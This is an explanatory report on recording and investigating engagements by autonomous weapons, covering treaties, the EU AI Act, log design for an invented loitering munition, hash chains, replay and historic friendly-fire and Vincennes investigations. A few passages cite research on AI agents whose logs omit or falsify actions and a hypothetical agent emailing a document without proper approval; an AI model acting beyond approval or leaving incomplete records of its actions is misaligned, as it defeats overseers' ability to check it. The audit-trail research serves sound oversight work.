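The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though Russia and China have not. Endorsing states should ensure that military AI systems "are developed with methodologies, data sources, design procedures, and documentation" that their own defence personnel can audit. The word "developed" indicates that this provision refers to records of how a system was built. The declaration also calls for testing across a system's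 life and for ways to detect unintended behaviour. Logs make both easier, but the declaration is not legally binding and does not require a state to keep the log of an attack.

### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles are not binding and do not mention logs.

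The states did not adopt the possible elements in the expert group's September 2026 report as rules, so any wording in it on records or traceability remains a proposal. They met again for the convention's review conference. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described the conference beforehand as a chance to decide what could form the basis of an instrument.

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), and the conference ran past its planned end. On the final morning Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold notes that this instrument has no clear content or settled legal status. It could eventually become a binding protocol, but a single determined state could delay that at a later meeting. JURIST's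 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Afterwards the group's director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay put civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, another campaigning organisation, called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Both were complaining about the lack of a binding treaty. The 98 states that supported a treaty did not necessarily support any particular rule on logs.

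A duty to log would suit the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already prohibits scattering mines without recording them. Drafters could follow that model for autonomous weapons by prohibiting their use without a working recorder, but they would have to extend the purpose of the records from clearing munitions to explaining attacks.

### The European Union's rule for civilian systems

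Article 12 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording ..." throughout their lifetime. These include many systems used in policing, hiring and border control. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Companies that supply the systems, and organisations that use them, must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Breaches of these duties can lead to fines.

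The Act's most specific logging requirements cover remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a suspect's face out of a crowd. For each use, the log must contain at least the start and end times, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who checked the result. With a few changes, an investigator could use the same list to answer many of the questions about a target recommendation, though it would not show why the software matched two faces.

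Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. If a company sells the same face-matching software to a police force and an army, it must build in logging because the software also has a civilian purpose. The police must keep their logs, but the Act does not require the army to turn logging on.

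The exclusion rests partly on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the more appropriate framework for lethal force. This explains why the EU did not regulate armies, but international law has not yet filled the gap on engagement logs. The Act's own logging rule also weakens the claim that nobody could draft a general one for AI, although there has been little time to see how well it works. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

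| Rule | Legal force | Whom it binds | Does it require a record of each engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Internal order | The Pentagon and the armed services | Not expressly; it covers design, testing and some later data collection |
| Kelly's bill | Proposal | The Pentagon | Yes, as far as practicable |
| Schiff's bill | Proposal | The Pentagon | Yes, for the AI-enabled weapons it covers |
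| JSP 936 | Internal policy | The British ministry and forces; suppliers through contracts | Not expressly |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | NATO and its members | No |
| Political Declaration | Political commitment | States that endorse it | No |
| UN guiding principles | Political commitment | States party to the convention | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Binding law | Suppliers and users of high-risk civilian systems | It requires logs of relevant events, but excludes purely military use |

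### Whether a binding duty is needed

Governments that oppose new binding rules usually argue that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, however it selects its targets. Britain took this position in its 2022 policy. On this view, states already have a legal reason to keep evidence because they must investigate suspected war crimes, and detailed logging requirements belong in military manuals and contracts, which officials can update as the technology changes.

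Armed forces also have their own reasons to keep logs. Engineers want to know why a drone missed, and commanders want to know how many munitions remain. But these reasons are weakest in the cases where investigators most need the records. If a weapon correctly follows its instructions and destroys the wrong house, the engineers may have nothing to fix and no reason to keep the data.

A detailed logging duty would create practical and security problems. A small drone may lack the power for a recorder or a secure way to send its data home. An enemy who recovers a recorder might learn which vehicles the software fails to recognise, and paint its own to look like them. Encryption reduces that risk but does not remove it. These are good arguments against requiring the same log from a hand-launched drone and a large aircraft. They hardly apply to targeting software in a headquarters, where electricity,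 storage and a secure network are available.

Kelly's wording allows for these differences by requiring only what is practicable. Its weakness is that the armed forces will usually decide for themselves what is practicable. A drafter could limit their discretion by requiring a written explanation, before a weapon enters service, for each kind of data it will not save.

Supporters of a statute do not want such protections to depend on whoever runs the defence ministry. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to put strong rules in the fiscal 2027 bill. Recent American experience partly supports this argument. The Pentagon's instruction on civilian harm remained in force while the department cut most of the staff who carried it out. A statute would be harder to withdraw, but Congress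 would also have to fund the people who enforce it. The committee's text would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check whether covered systems work as intended, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Logging is somewhat less vulnerable to staff cuts than most safeguards. A recorder built into a targeting program can keep saving data even if the office responsible for reading it has closed. A later government, court or parliamentary committee could still examine the files if nobody had deleted them.

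A treaty is harder to justify than national legislation because other governments could not easily check whether a state was keeping its logs, and the states most likely to hide an unlawful attack may never join. The United States could also accept a logging duty that Congress can amend while opposing an international one that it cannot change alone. The Senate committee's support for the records clause is therefore poor evidence that the United States would accept a similar treaty clause in Geneva.

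A treaty duty to keep logs would still change court cases. Relatives of people killed by a weapon without a log could cite its absence as a breach, instead of having to argue that the duty to investigate implies a duty to install a recorder.

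## How an autonomous system's actions are recorded

Kelly's bill would require weapons to keep records, but engineers would have to work out what to save. The choice depends on what an investigator will want to know and how much data the weapon can transmit before it explodes.

### An invented example

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. In this invented example, a munition searches an area of 4 by 4 km for air-defence vehicles. After 40 minutes, its software misclassifies a civilian lorry as a missile launcher, and the munition hits the lorry and kills its driver.

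The munition writes ten 1 kB log entries a second, which comes to 24 MB over the 2,400 seconds of flight. Video at 5 Mbit/s adds 1.5 GB. A cheap memory card could hold both, but the explosion destroys the card, so investigators have only what the munition sent by radio. Its radio link carries 100 kbit/s, which is enough for the log entries but not the video.

| Data | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
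| One log entry | 1 kB | 0.08 seconds |
| One compressed still image | 100 kB | 8 seconds |
| Event data from the last 20 seconds | 200 kB | 16 seconds |
| All event data | 24 MB | 32 minutes |
| All video | 1.5 GB | About 33 hours |

The event data need 80 kbit/s, so the munition can send them as it flies, provided nobody jams the link. It can send at most 2 percent of the video, and the rest is lost on impact.

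If jamming starts five minutes before impact, headquarters loses only an eighth of the event data, but the lost data may include the munition's selection of the lorry as a target. Engineers can reduce this risk by programming the munition to send the most important data first. A still image of the lorry and the entry that labels it a launcher take about eight seconds to send. They are more useful to an investigator than half an hour of entries about empty fields, so the munition should send them as soon as it selects a target.

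### The layers of a log

A useful log has eight layers, and each answers a different question. The entries in the last column continue the invented example.

| Layer | Question it answers | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Software and model version | Which program made the choice? | Targeting software 4.2 |
| Mission settings | What had people told the weapon to do? | Attack air-defence vehicles inside the square that score 0.80 or more |
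| Sensor inputs | What could the weapon detect? | Infrared image of the lorry |
| Detections with confidence scores | What did the software take each object for? | Minute 12: launcher, 0.61. Minute 39: launcher, 0.83 |
| Rules applied | Which checks did the target pass? | Inside the square: yes. Score high enough: yes. On the no-strike list: no |
| Human inputs with times | Who could have stepped in, and did they? | Operator armed the munition at launch and sent no later command |
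| Action | What did the weapon do? | Dive began 17 seconds before impact |
| Outcome | What did it hit? | Signal lost; a second drone filmed a burning lorry |

Without the software version, nobody can match the attack to the right test reports. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version was running, with which settings, who had approved it and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many organisations those facts are scattered across software tools and email threads. For weapons, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each autonomous system with the state of its model, and tying the weapon's legal review to that state. If the reviewers had assessed only version 4.1, the log would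 then show that the munition flew with a version they had not assessed.

Sensor inputs and detections are most useful together. An investigator needs the image to judge whether a person would have recognised the lorry that the software scored at 0.83, and the detection record to tell whether the software misread the lorry or the munition missed a real launcher nearby. The log should also cover objects that the software rejected. In the example, the software scored the same lorry at 0.61 in minute 12, so engineers can look for what changed, such as the viewing angle or the load.

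The rules that a log can record are those in the program around the neural network. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, outlines a hypothetical targeting system with two parts. One part may use neural networks to recognise objects and predict the results of an attack, and the other applies explicit legal tests. The proportionality test, for instance, divides the expected civilian harm by the expected military advantage and rejects the attack if the result exceeds a set threshold. A log could record the expected harm, the expected advantage, the threshold and whether the test rejected the attack.

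Such an entry would show that the system ran the test, but not that the numbers were right. In Kwik and colleagues' design, the numbers come from a function trained on people's ratings of possible outcomes. If the software had misclassified the lorry as a launcher and its driver as a soldier, it could have estimated the expected civilian harm as zero, and the attack would have passed the test.

The record of a human input needs to identify what the person approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, emails a document to a press address. The agent's log contains a user's click on "confirm", but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of anyone approving that recipient and that attachment, so the click does not satisfy the firm's policy. The operator in the munition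 example likewise approved a launch, not an attack on a particular lorry. If the munition had requested approval for the attack, the log should contain the image on the operator's screen, the target's position and the time of the reply, though even these would not show what the operator understood.

The munition cannot record the outcome of the strike because the strike destroys it, so someone has to film or visit the site. That record and the munition's own should carry the same engagement number so that investigators can match them.

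### What a hash chain can and cannot show

Investigators also need to know whether anyone changed the log afterwards. Engineers usually deal with this by using a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to find two inputs that share one. A hash chain applies the function to each entry in turn:

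h(i) = H(h(i-1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint stored with the entry. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so the last one depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose an officer wants the munition's mistake to look more understandable and changes the lorry's score from 0.83 to 0.93 in entry 23,000 of 24,000. The stored fingerprint no longer matches the entry, and anyone who recalculates the chain will notice. But the officer could also use a computer to recalculate that fingerprint and the thousand after it in a fraction of a second, and the chain would then be valid even though the log is false.

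The chain therefore protects the log only if someone outside the officer's control already holds one of the later fingerprints. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that logs an operator keeps in its own systems still require others to trust the operator. A typical fingerprint is only 32 bytes long and does not reveal the entries, so headquarters could send one to an independent inspector every few seconds while keeping the log itself secret.

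Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these protections on simulated logs of 10,000 events from AI agents. A plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry depended on it. They fixed this by also sealing the entries in batches of 100. For a weapon, the final entries matter most. A munition recording ten entries a second would take ten seconds to fill a batch, so it would have to seal its last batch early, just before impact.

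A hash chain cannot show that the recorder failed to make an entry. If the munition's software detected a person beside the lorry and never logged it, the chain would still verify, because it covers only the entries that exist. Zhao proves the general point by comparing two possible histories, one in which the system did only what its log contains and one in which it also did something it left out. The log is identical in both, so nobody can tell them apart from the log alone. Signatures and outside fingerprints do not help, since they too cover only the entries the system submitted.

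*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hash chain can verify false records. The researchers added a hash chain to a coding agent's log, then made the agent's software write 28 false records. Fourteen left out a reply from the AI model, and the other 14 included an invented sentence. The chain verified all 28. In 19 of 28 runs, another widely used coding agent, running exactly as released, failed to log actions that the model had requested.

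Dai and colleagues could detect such faults because a separate program kept its own log of the messages to and from the model. In one test, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. A munition's actions could also be logged separately. The ground station can record every command it sends, and the flight controller can record steering commands independently of the targeting computer. If the ground station's log contains an order to abort and the targeting log does not, investigators know that either the order never arrived or the targeting log is incomplete.

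Writing numbered entries at a fixed rate, such as ten a second, also helps because any entries the munition skips leave an obvious gap. However, an entry can still leave out something the munition detected.

### Replaying a decision

In addition to reading the log of what the system did, investigators can run a replay, in which the software processes the saved inputs again, to see whether it does the same thing. They can then change one detail, for example by masking the lorry's long load in the image, and see whether the software still classifies the lorry as a launcher.

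An exact replay needs the same model, inputs, settings and random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so the same seed produces the same "random" choices. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends recording every input that could differ between runs.

Even runs with identical seeds may differ, because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that language models can produce different text for this reason even when they always choose the most likely next word. According to *AgentReplay* (2026), changing the hardware or the number of requests a server processes together can change a model's choice. In a weapon, such differences would matter mainly when a score is very close to the threshold.

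Engineers can avoid the problem by controlling the conditions under which a model runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs from 1,000 runs of a language model by restricting how a server can speed up its calculations. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites a system that achieved identical results on fixed types of processor. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a model replays exactly when it runs alone on a local machine with a fixed seed, while the outputs of models on shared commercial servers vary. A munition that runs one model on one known chip should therefore be easier to replay than a language model that a headquarters reaches through a shared server.

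The munition's inputs are the harder problem. The 24 MB of event data include scores but not the images that were scored, so the force cannot repeat the classification. A recovered video might not be enough either, because compression discards detail that the software may have used, and the same is true of the single still image. Tests on pictures of similar lorries would show how often the model makes this mistake, but not whether the same fault caused this attack.

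### Recorders in aircraft, cars and robots

Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*). For one class of aircraft, British rules require a recorder that starts automatically and keeps at least the last 25 hours of data (CAA, *SPO.IDE.A.145 Flight data recorder*). Investigators must also be able to match its data accurately with what the crew saw on their instruments. A similar requirement for targeting software would preserve what the operator's screen displayed.

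The FAA's *25 hour cockpit voice recorder cvr requirement new aircraft production* (2026) raised the minimum length of cockpit sound recordings from 2 hours to 25 on newly built aircraft in the United States, to give investigators more of what led up to an accident.

Flight recorders are useful because they survive crashes and people can find them. Singapore's *AS-2 Flight Recorders*, issued by CAAS, requires fixed recorder containers to be bright orange and crash-protected ones to carry reflective material that helps searchers. A munition is designed to explode, often on ground that its own side cannot reach, so a recorder that transmits its data is a closer model. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, already covers systems that transmit flight recorder data in its standard for crash-protected recorders.

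Car recorders save much less. The NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator, raised the number of readings of each measurement before a crash from 10 (two a second for 5 seconds) to 200 (ten a second for 20 seconds). After petitions against the rule, the NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed it, phasing it in over four years from September 2028.

A recording of the last twenty seconds would cover the munition's dive and perhaps its final classification of the lorry, but not minute 12, when the software scored the same lorry too low to attack. A short recording suits a car crash because the final steering and braking explain a great deal, but a weapon that searches for most of an hour may make its important mistake much earlier.

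The "ethical black box" is a proposed recorder for robots, designed mainly for social robots, which interact with people. The 2022 draft standard by Winfield and colleagues covers sensor readings, movements and decisions. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. Under the draft, the recorder also stores the robot's clock time separately, in case it differs from the recorder's. In the munition example, if the operator had sent an abort command, a clock error of a few seconds could make a late command look as if it had arrived in time.

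*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". But the draft standard makes the robot's decision and the reason for it an optional field, and camera images are also optional. Each record has a checksum, but it isn't designed to resist deliberate tampering, so someone who edits a record can calculate a new one. The draft would therefore need stricter rules before a court could rely on the records in a dispute with the robot's owner.

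*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident involving a volunteer in a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers investigated it by interviewing witnesses and comparing their accounts with the black box data. Armed forces could run similar exercises before buying a weapon to find out whether investigators can answer their questions from its log.

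### Audit trails for AI agents

Software developers now face a problem close to the military one, because AI agents can take thousands of actions without a person watching each one. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues saves eight kinds of information about each action:

- the action that the model proposed
- the rules that the system checked, and the results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
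- its effects
- the sources that the agent had consulted
- the software versions
- any other agent that requested the action

Most of these correspond to layers of a weapon's log. The last would be useful when one drone in a group passes a target to another. The recorder omits the model's written reasoning, partly because AI companies may forbid customers to log it.

Separate, labelled fields make a log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log of a simulated incident for one particular safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search of the labelled fields returned only the correct entry. The difference may be smaller in practice, since the researchers wrote both the incident and the searches.

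Most current products are far behind this prototype. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of records on a scale that starts at no protection and rises to logs that only allow additions, then hash chains, then signed records. But a signed log can still be incomplete, so a military buyer should ask for a second log from a component the agent does not control.

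In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Zhao gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The international and European standards for AI logging were still awaiting final approval in September 2026. Armed forces that want to copy a finished civilian standard will have to wait, but they could already write the main layers into their contracts.

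### Weight, cost and computing power

An airliner's crash-proof recorder weighs several kilograms, more than some hand-launched munitions. Most of that weight is armour, which a munition does not need if it transmits its important data. Aviation regulators also allow lighter recorders. Singapore's rules, for example, include a class of lightweight recorders, which may store flight data, cockpit sound, images or transmitted messages.

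Logging also takes computing power. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on self-driving vehicles, warns that heavy logging uses resources the vehicle needs for steering and control. It concludes that regulators need to set specific logging standards in advance, since developers will otherwise make this trade-off privately. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), written for a US commission on AI and national security, similarly advises weighing the value of recorded data against the bandwidth, computing and storage it requires.

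Recording event data appears to require little processing time or storage. The prototype from Bindschaedler and colleagues needed about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes for a typical entry. At ten entries a second, it would occupy the processor for about 0.05 percent of the time. A munition's chip may be much slower than the researchers' computer, but this load is small enough to leave ample spare capacity. Video requires much more, but engineers can limit it to still images of objects that the software rates as serious candidates for attack.

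### Radio signals that give the weapon away

If a munition transmits for 40 minutes, the enemy has that long to locate it or its operators. This objection is stronger than the one about weight, because air-defence units are often good at detecting signals.

The munition could wait to transmit until it has selected a target. The enemy would then have only seconds to react, and the attack would soon reveal the munition anyway. In the example, a still image and the last 20 seconds of event data would take 24 seconds to send, but the dive lasts only 17 seconds. The munition could therefore start sending before it dives, or send the image and a few key entries first. A narrow beam towards a friendly aircraft would be harder to detect than a signal in all directions, but the antenna adds weight and an aircraft has to be in position to receive the data.

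None of this works if the enemy jams the link completely. Designers could program the munition to attack only after it receives confirmation that the target image has arrived. But the enemy could then protect its launchers by jamming, so many commanders would reject this rule for a battlefield full of military vehicles. It makes more sense near a town or a main road, where a mistaken attack is more likely to kill civilians. The log on the ground should record whether this rule was on, so that investigators can see who decided to let the munition attack without sending evidence.

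### Capture by the enemy

Some munitions crash without exploding, and an enemy who recovers the memory from one could learn the software's weaknesses, where the munition searched, and what it was searching for.

How well encryption protects the log depends on the method. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events without revealing the thousands of others. But all the keys come from one master secret, and an enemy who captured a munition carrying that secret could decrypt the whole log. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using one key to encrypt data and another to decrypt them. The munition carries only the encryption key, and the decryption key stays at headquarters. Entries still in working memory when the munition crashed would remain exposed, but the enemy could not read the stored log.

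A force might prefer a munition that wipes its memory after a failed attack so that an enemy can't read it, but wiping also destroys the evidence if the munition has hurt someone, for example by crashing into a house. An encrypted log keeps the data secret and still lets the force read it if it recovers the wreck. An enemy who captures an intact munition gets the camera, the radio and the targeting software even if the munition keeps no log, and an enemy who extracts the software can test it on as many vehicles as it likes.

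## How an investigation uses the record to decide who is responsible

A recovered log can show how the munition came to hit the lorry, but who is responsible for the driver's death depends on which law the investigator applies. The same log may clear the operator of a crime and help prove that the state broke the law. Investigators therefore need to know what each route to accountability requires before they can tell which records matter.

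### What each route requires

| Route | What someone must prove | Records that can prove it |
|---|---|---|
| War crime by an individual | The person took part in an unlawful attack during an armed conflict, with the required intent or knowledge | Orders, settings, launch log, briefings, messages, damage assessment |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime; the commander had effective control over them, knew or should have known, and failed to prevent or punish it | Chain of command, incident reports with the times they arrived, earlier complaints, disciplinary files |
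| State responsibility | The conduct is attributable to the state and breached one of its obligations | Unit and launch records, target file, weapons review, evidence of precautions |
| Administrative investigation | Someone broke a rule, or a system or procedure failed | Standing orders, training and maintenance records, software versions |
| Safety investigation | What caused the accident and what would prevent another; nobody has to be at fault | Full technical log, wreckage, maintenance history, confidential interviews |

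In a war crimes trial, the hardest element to prove is usually the attacker's state of mind. An operator who deliberately sends a munition to attack civilians is guilty under any of the usual definitions of the required state of mind. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that the definitions differ when the operator only knew of a risk. Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to act "wilfully", which the ICRC and international tribunals take to include recklessness, or seeing a risk and taking it anyway. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and many scholars think that this generally excludes recklessness. Neither treaty makes carelessness a war crime, though some states punish it under their own laws. A note warning the operator about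 civilian lorries could therefore be enough to convict in one court and not in another.

Failing to verify a target breaches Article 57 of the protocol but is not itself a war crime. Prosecutors can still use the failure as evidence of intent, so they need to know which checks the operator skipped. The law is unsettled on whether a person who could have stopped an unlawful attack, and did not, commits the crime by omission. A log can show when the operator last had a chance to abort, but a court would still have to decide whether failing to abort was a crime.

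Command responsibility has a lower mental threshold, because a commander can be guilty of failing to find out. If operators repeatedly launched munitions at villages outside the approved area, and the commander was sent three reports about the launches, the times those reports arrived could decide the case. But the doctrine fits a machine's mistake badly, because it requires a subordinate's crime and a munition cannot form an intent. Some lawyers compare an autonomous weapon to a subordinate, but Bo and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the UN guiding principle that accountability cannot pass to machines. If the operator committed no crime, a prosecutor has to rely on what the commander personally ordered.

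Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for its breaches even if no individual is guilty. These include omissions, such as fielding a weapon without a legal review. The dispute is usually about whether there was a breach. Lawyers disagree about when an unintended attack on civilians breaks the law and when it is an accident, so the state will want records of the precautions it took.

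Administrative investigations in the United States generally decide what is more likely than not. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a commander can lose a post on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction.

### The information available at the time

Investigators judge a commander on the information reasonably available when the commander decided. The best-known precedent is the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic by an American tribunal at Nuremberg in 1947 and 1948. Rendulic had ordered the destruction of homes across northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army. The Soviets largely did not pursue it, but the judges acquitted him on that charge because of how the situation had appeared to him. They convicted him of other crimes. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that commanders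 must decide based on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time".

American investigators often reason in the same way. After an A-10 fired on US marines at Nasiriyah in March 2003, they found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had, according to the US Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004).

This rule makes records from before the strike far more valuable than later ones. A commander who writes a statement a week afterwards may mix earlier beliefs with facts learned from the wreckage, even when trying to be honest. A briefing file saved an hour before launch cannot contain that hindsight.

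Because of the word "reasonably", a commander cannot escape blame simply by not looking. An investigator needs briefings and messages to establish what information reached the commander, and the data in the force's systems, including data that nobody opened, to establish what else the commander could have obtained. The investigator also has to establish how much time the commander had.

The phrase "at the time" is harder to apply to autonomous weapons, because the commander may approve the launch 40 minutes before the software picks a target. The ICRC suggests that people must finish verifying the target before they launch. Sari (2026) disagrees in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, arguing that the duty to verify concerns the actual person or object attacked, so it cannot end before someone or something has identified that target. On the ICRC's view, the briefing before launch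 is the central evidence. If Sari is right, investigators also need the weapon's log to see how verification went after launch.

A commander who launches a munition without a radio link has less information during the search. This does not necessarily reduce the commander's responsibility, because investigators can judge the choice to launch without a link by what the commander knew about the area and the weapon.

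### The *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The US cruiser *Vincennes* was then fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The ship's missiles hit the airliner seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first public account. He said that the aircraft had been diving, that it was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, and that it was outside its normal air corridor. The investigation contradicted all three points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

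Investigators could correct this account because the ship's combat system had recorded its radar and identification data on magnetic tape. A courier took the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia, which signed for them three days after the attack and recovered nearly all the data. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the tapes second by second with the crew's testimony. The ship's written report, sent less than ten hours after the attack, was wrong in the same ways as the crew's memories.

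| | Ship's report that day | Data on the tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | About 12,950 feet at launch and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a civilian code |

The investigators found plausible explanations for some of the errors. The airliner was at 7,800 feet only as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. The sailor who reported a military code had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield for about 90 seconds, so it could have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. Once the crew believed that they faced an F-14, stress may have led some of them to fit new information to that belief. Three other people supported the sailor who reported the descent, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

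Investigators could tell from the tapes which buttons many operators had pressed, but they could not extract the same data for the captain, Will Rogers, or his two senior officers. They therefore had to rely on testimony for much of what Rogers saw and heard. They also could not fully explain the false reports of a descent. The sailor who made them may have misread his screen, or he may have called out distances that others heard as altitudes.

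The correct altitude was available on the ship throughout. Rogers' main adviser on air threats could have read it on the console in front of him, but he relayed the report of a descent without checking. The large displays Rogers was watching did not show altitude. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and for most of that time he was concentrating on the gunboats.

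Senior officers drew different conclusions from this evidence. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, recommended no discipline, although he thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, gave the adviser a letter of censure and thought the last false report may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the report was decisive and recommended withdrawing the letter. He wrote that Rogers had to be judged on "what was in his mind at the time". The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that he also ordered changes to the displays. Better tapes would not have ended this disagreement, because no instrument had recorded how much weight Rogers gave to each report.

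Clearing the crew left open whether the United States had broken international law. The ship's radio warnings had placed it in international waters, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places it in Iranian territorial waters. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, but the two states settled in 1996 before the court ruled. The United States paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

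Whether a commander is found at fault can depend on what counts as "available" information, as a more recent case shows. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two US Navy jets for Houthi missiles over the Red Sea. They shot one down and narrowly missed the other. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected safely. The ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing, and the people on watch did not know it was not working. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, investigators nevertheless called the captain's decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available". They reasoned that he could have understood and reduced the problems beforehand.

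Rogers' reviewers concentrated on the information he received during a few minutes of combat, while the *Gettysburg* investigators also looked at the preceding weeks. For an autonomous weapon, the longer period will usually matter more, because people make most of their decisions before launch. Maintenance reports, test results and warnings about earlier mistakes are therefore evidence of what a commander could have known.

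### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot is a closer precedent for autonomous weapons than the *Vincennes*, because its software classified incoming objects and the army had trained its crews to trust the result.

In the Tornado case, British investigators reconstructed events from the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from witnesses in both countries. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that flight path was one of the criteria the Patriot's computer used to identify missiles that home in on radar. The criteria covered many types of missile from around the world, and the Tornado matched them as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The computer also received no identification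 signal from the aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. For example, the Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and nobody had loaded one set of identification codes. The investigators also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. They could work this out because engineers had programmed the criteria as explicit rules that could be compared with the flight.

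The investigators were less certain about the Tornado's own identification equipment. They found no firm evidence that it had responded to a signal at any point in the mission, and thought a power failure was the most likely reason. Some such failures might not have triggered a cockpit warning, so the crew could have checked their switches correctly and still not known that the equipment had failed.

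US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed equipment and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed their rules, but it also criticised the rules, the training and the software's criteria. Someone who read only the American finding could conclude that a better transponder would solve the problem.

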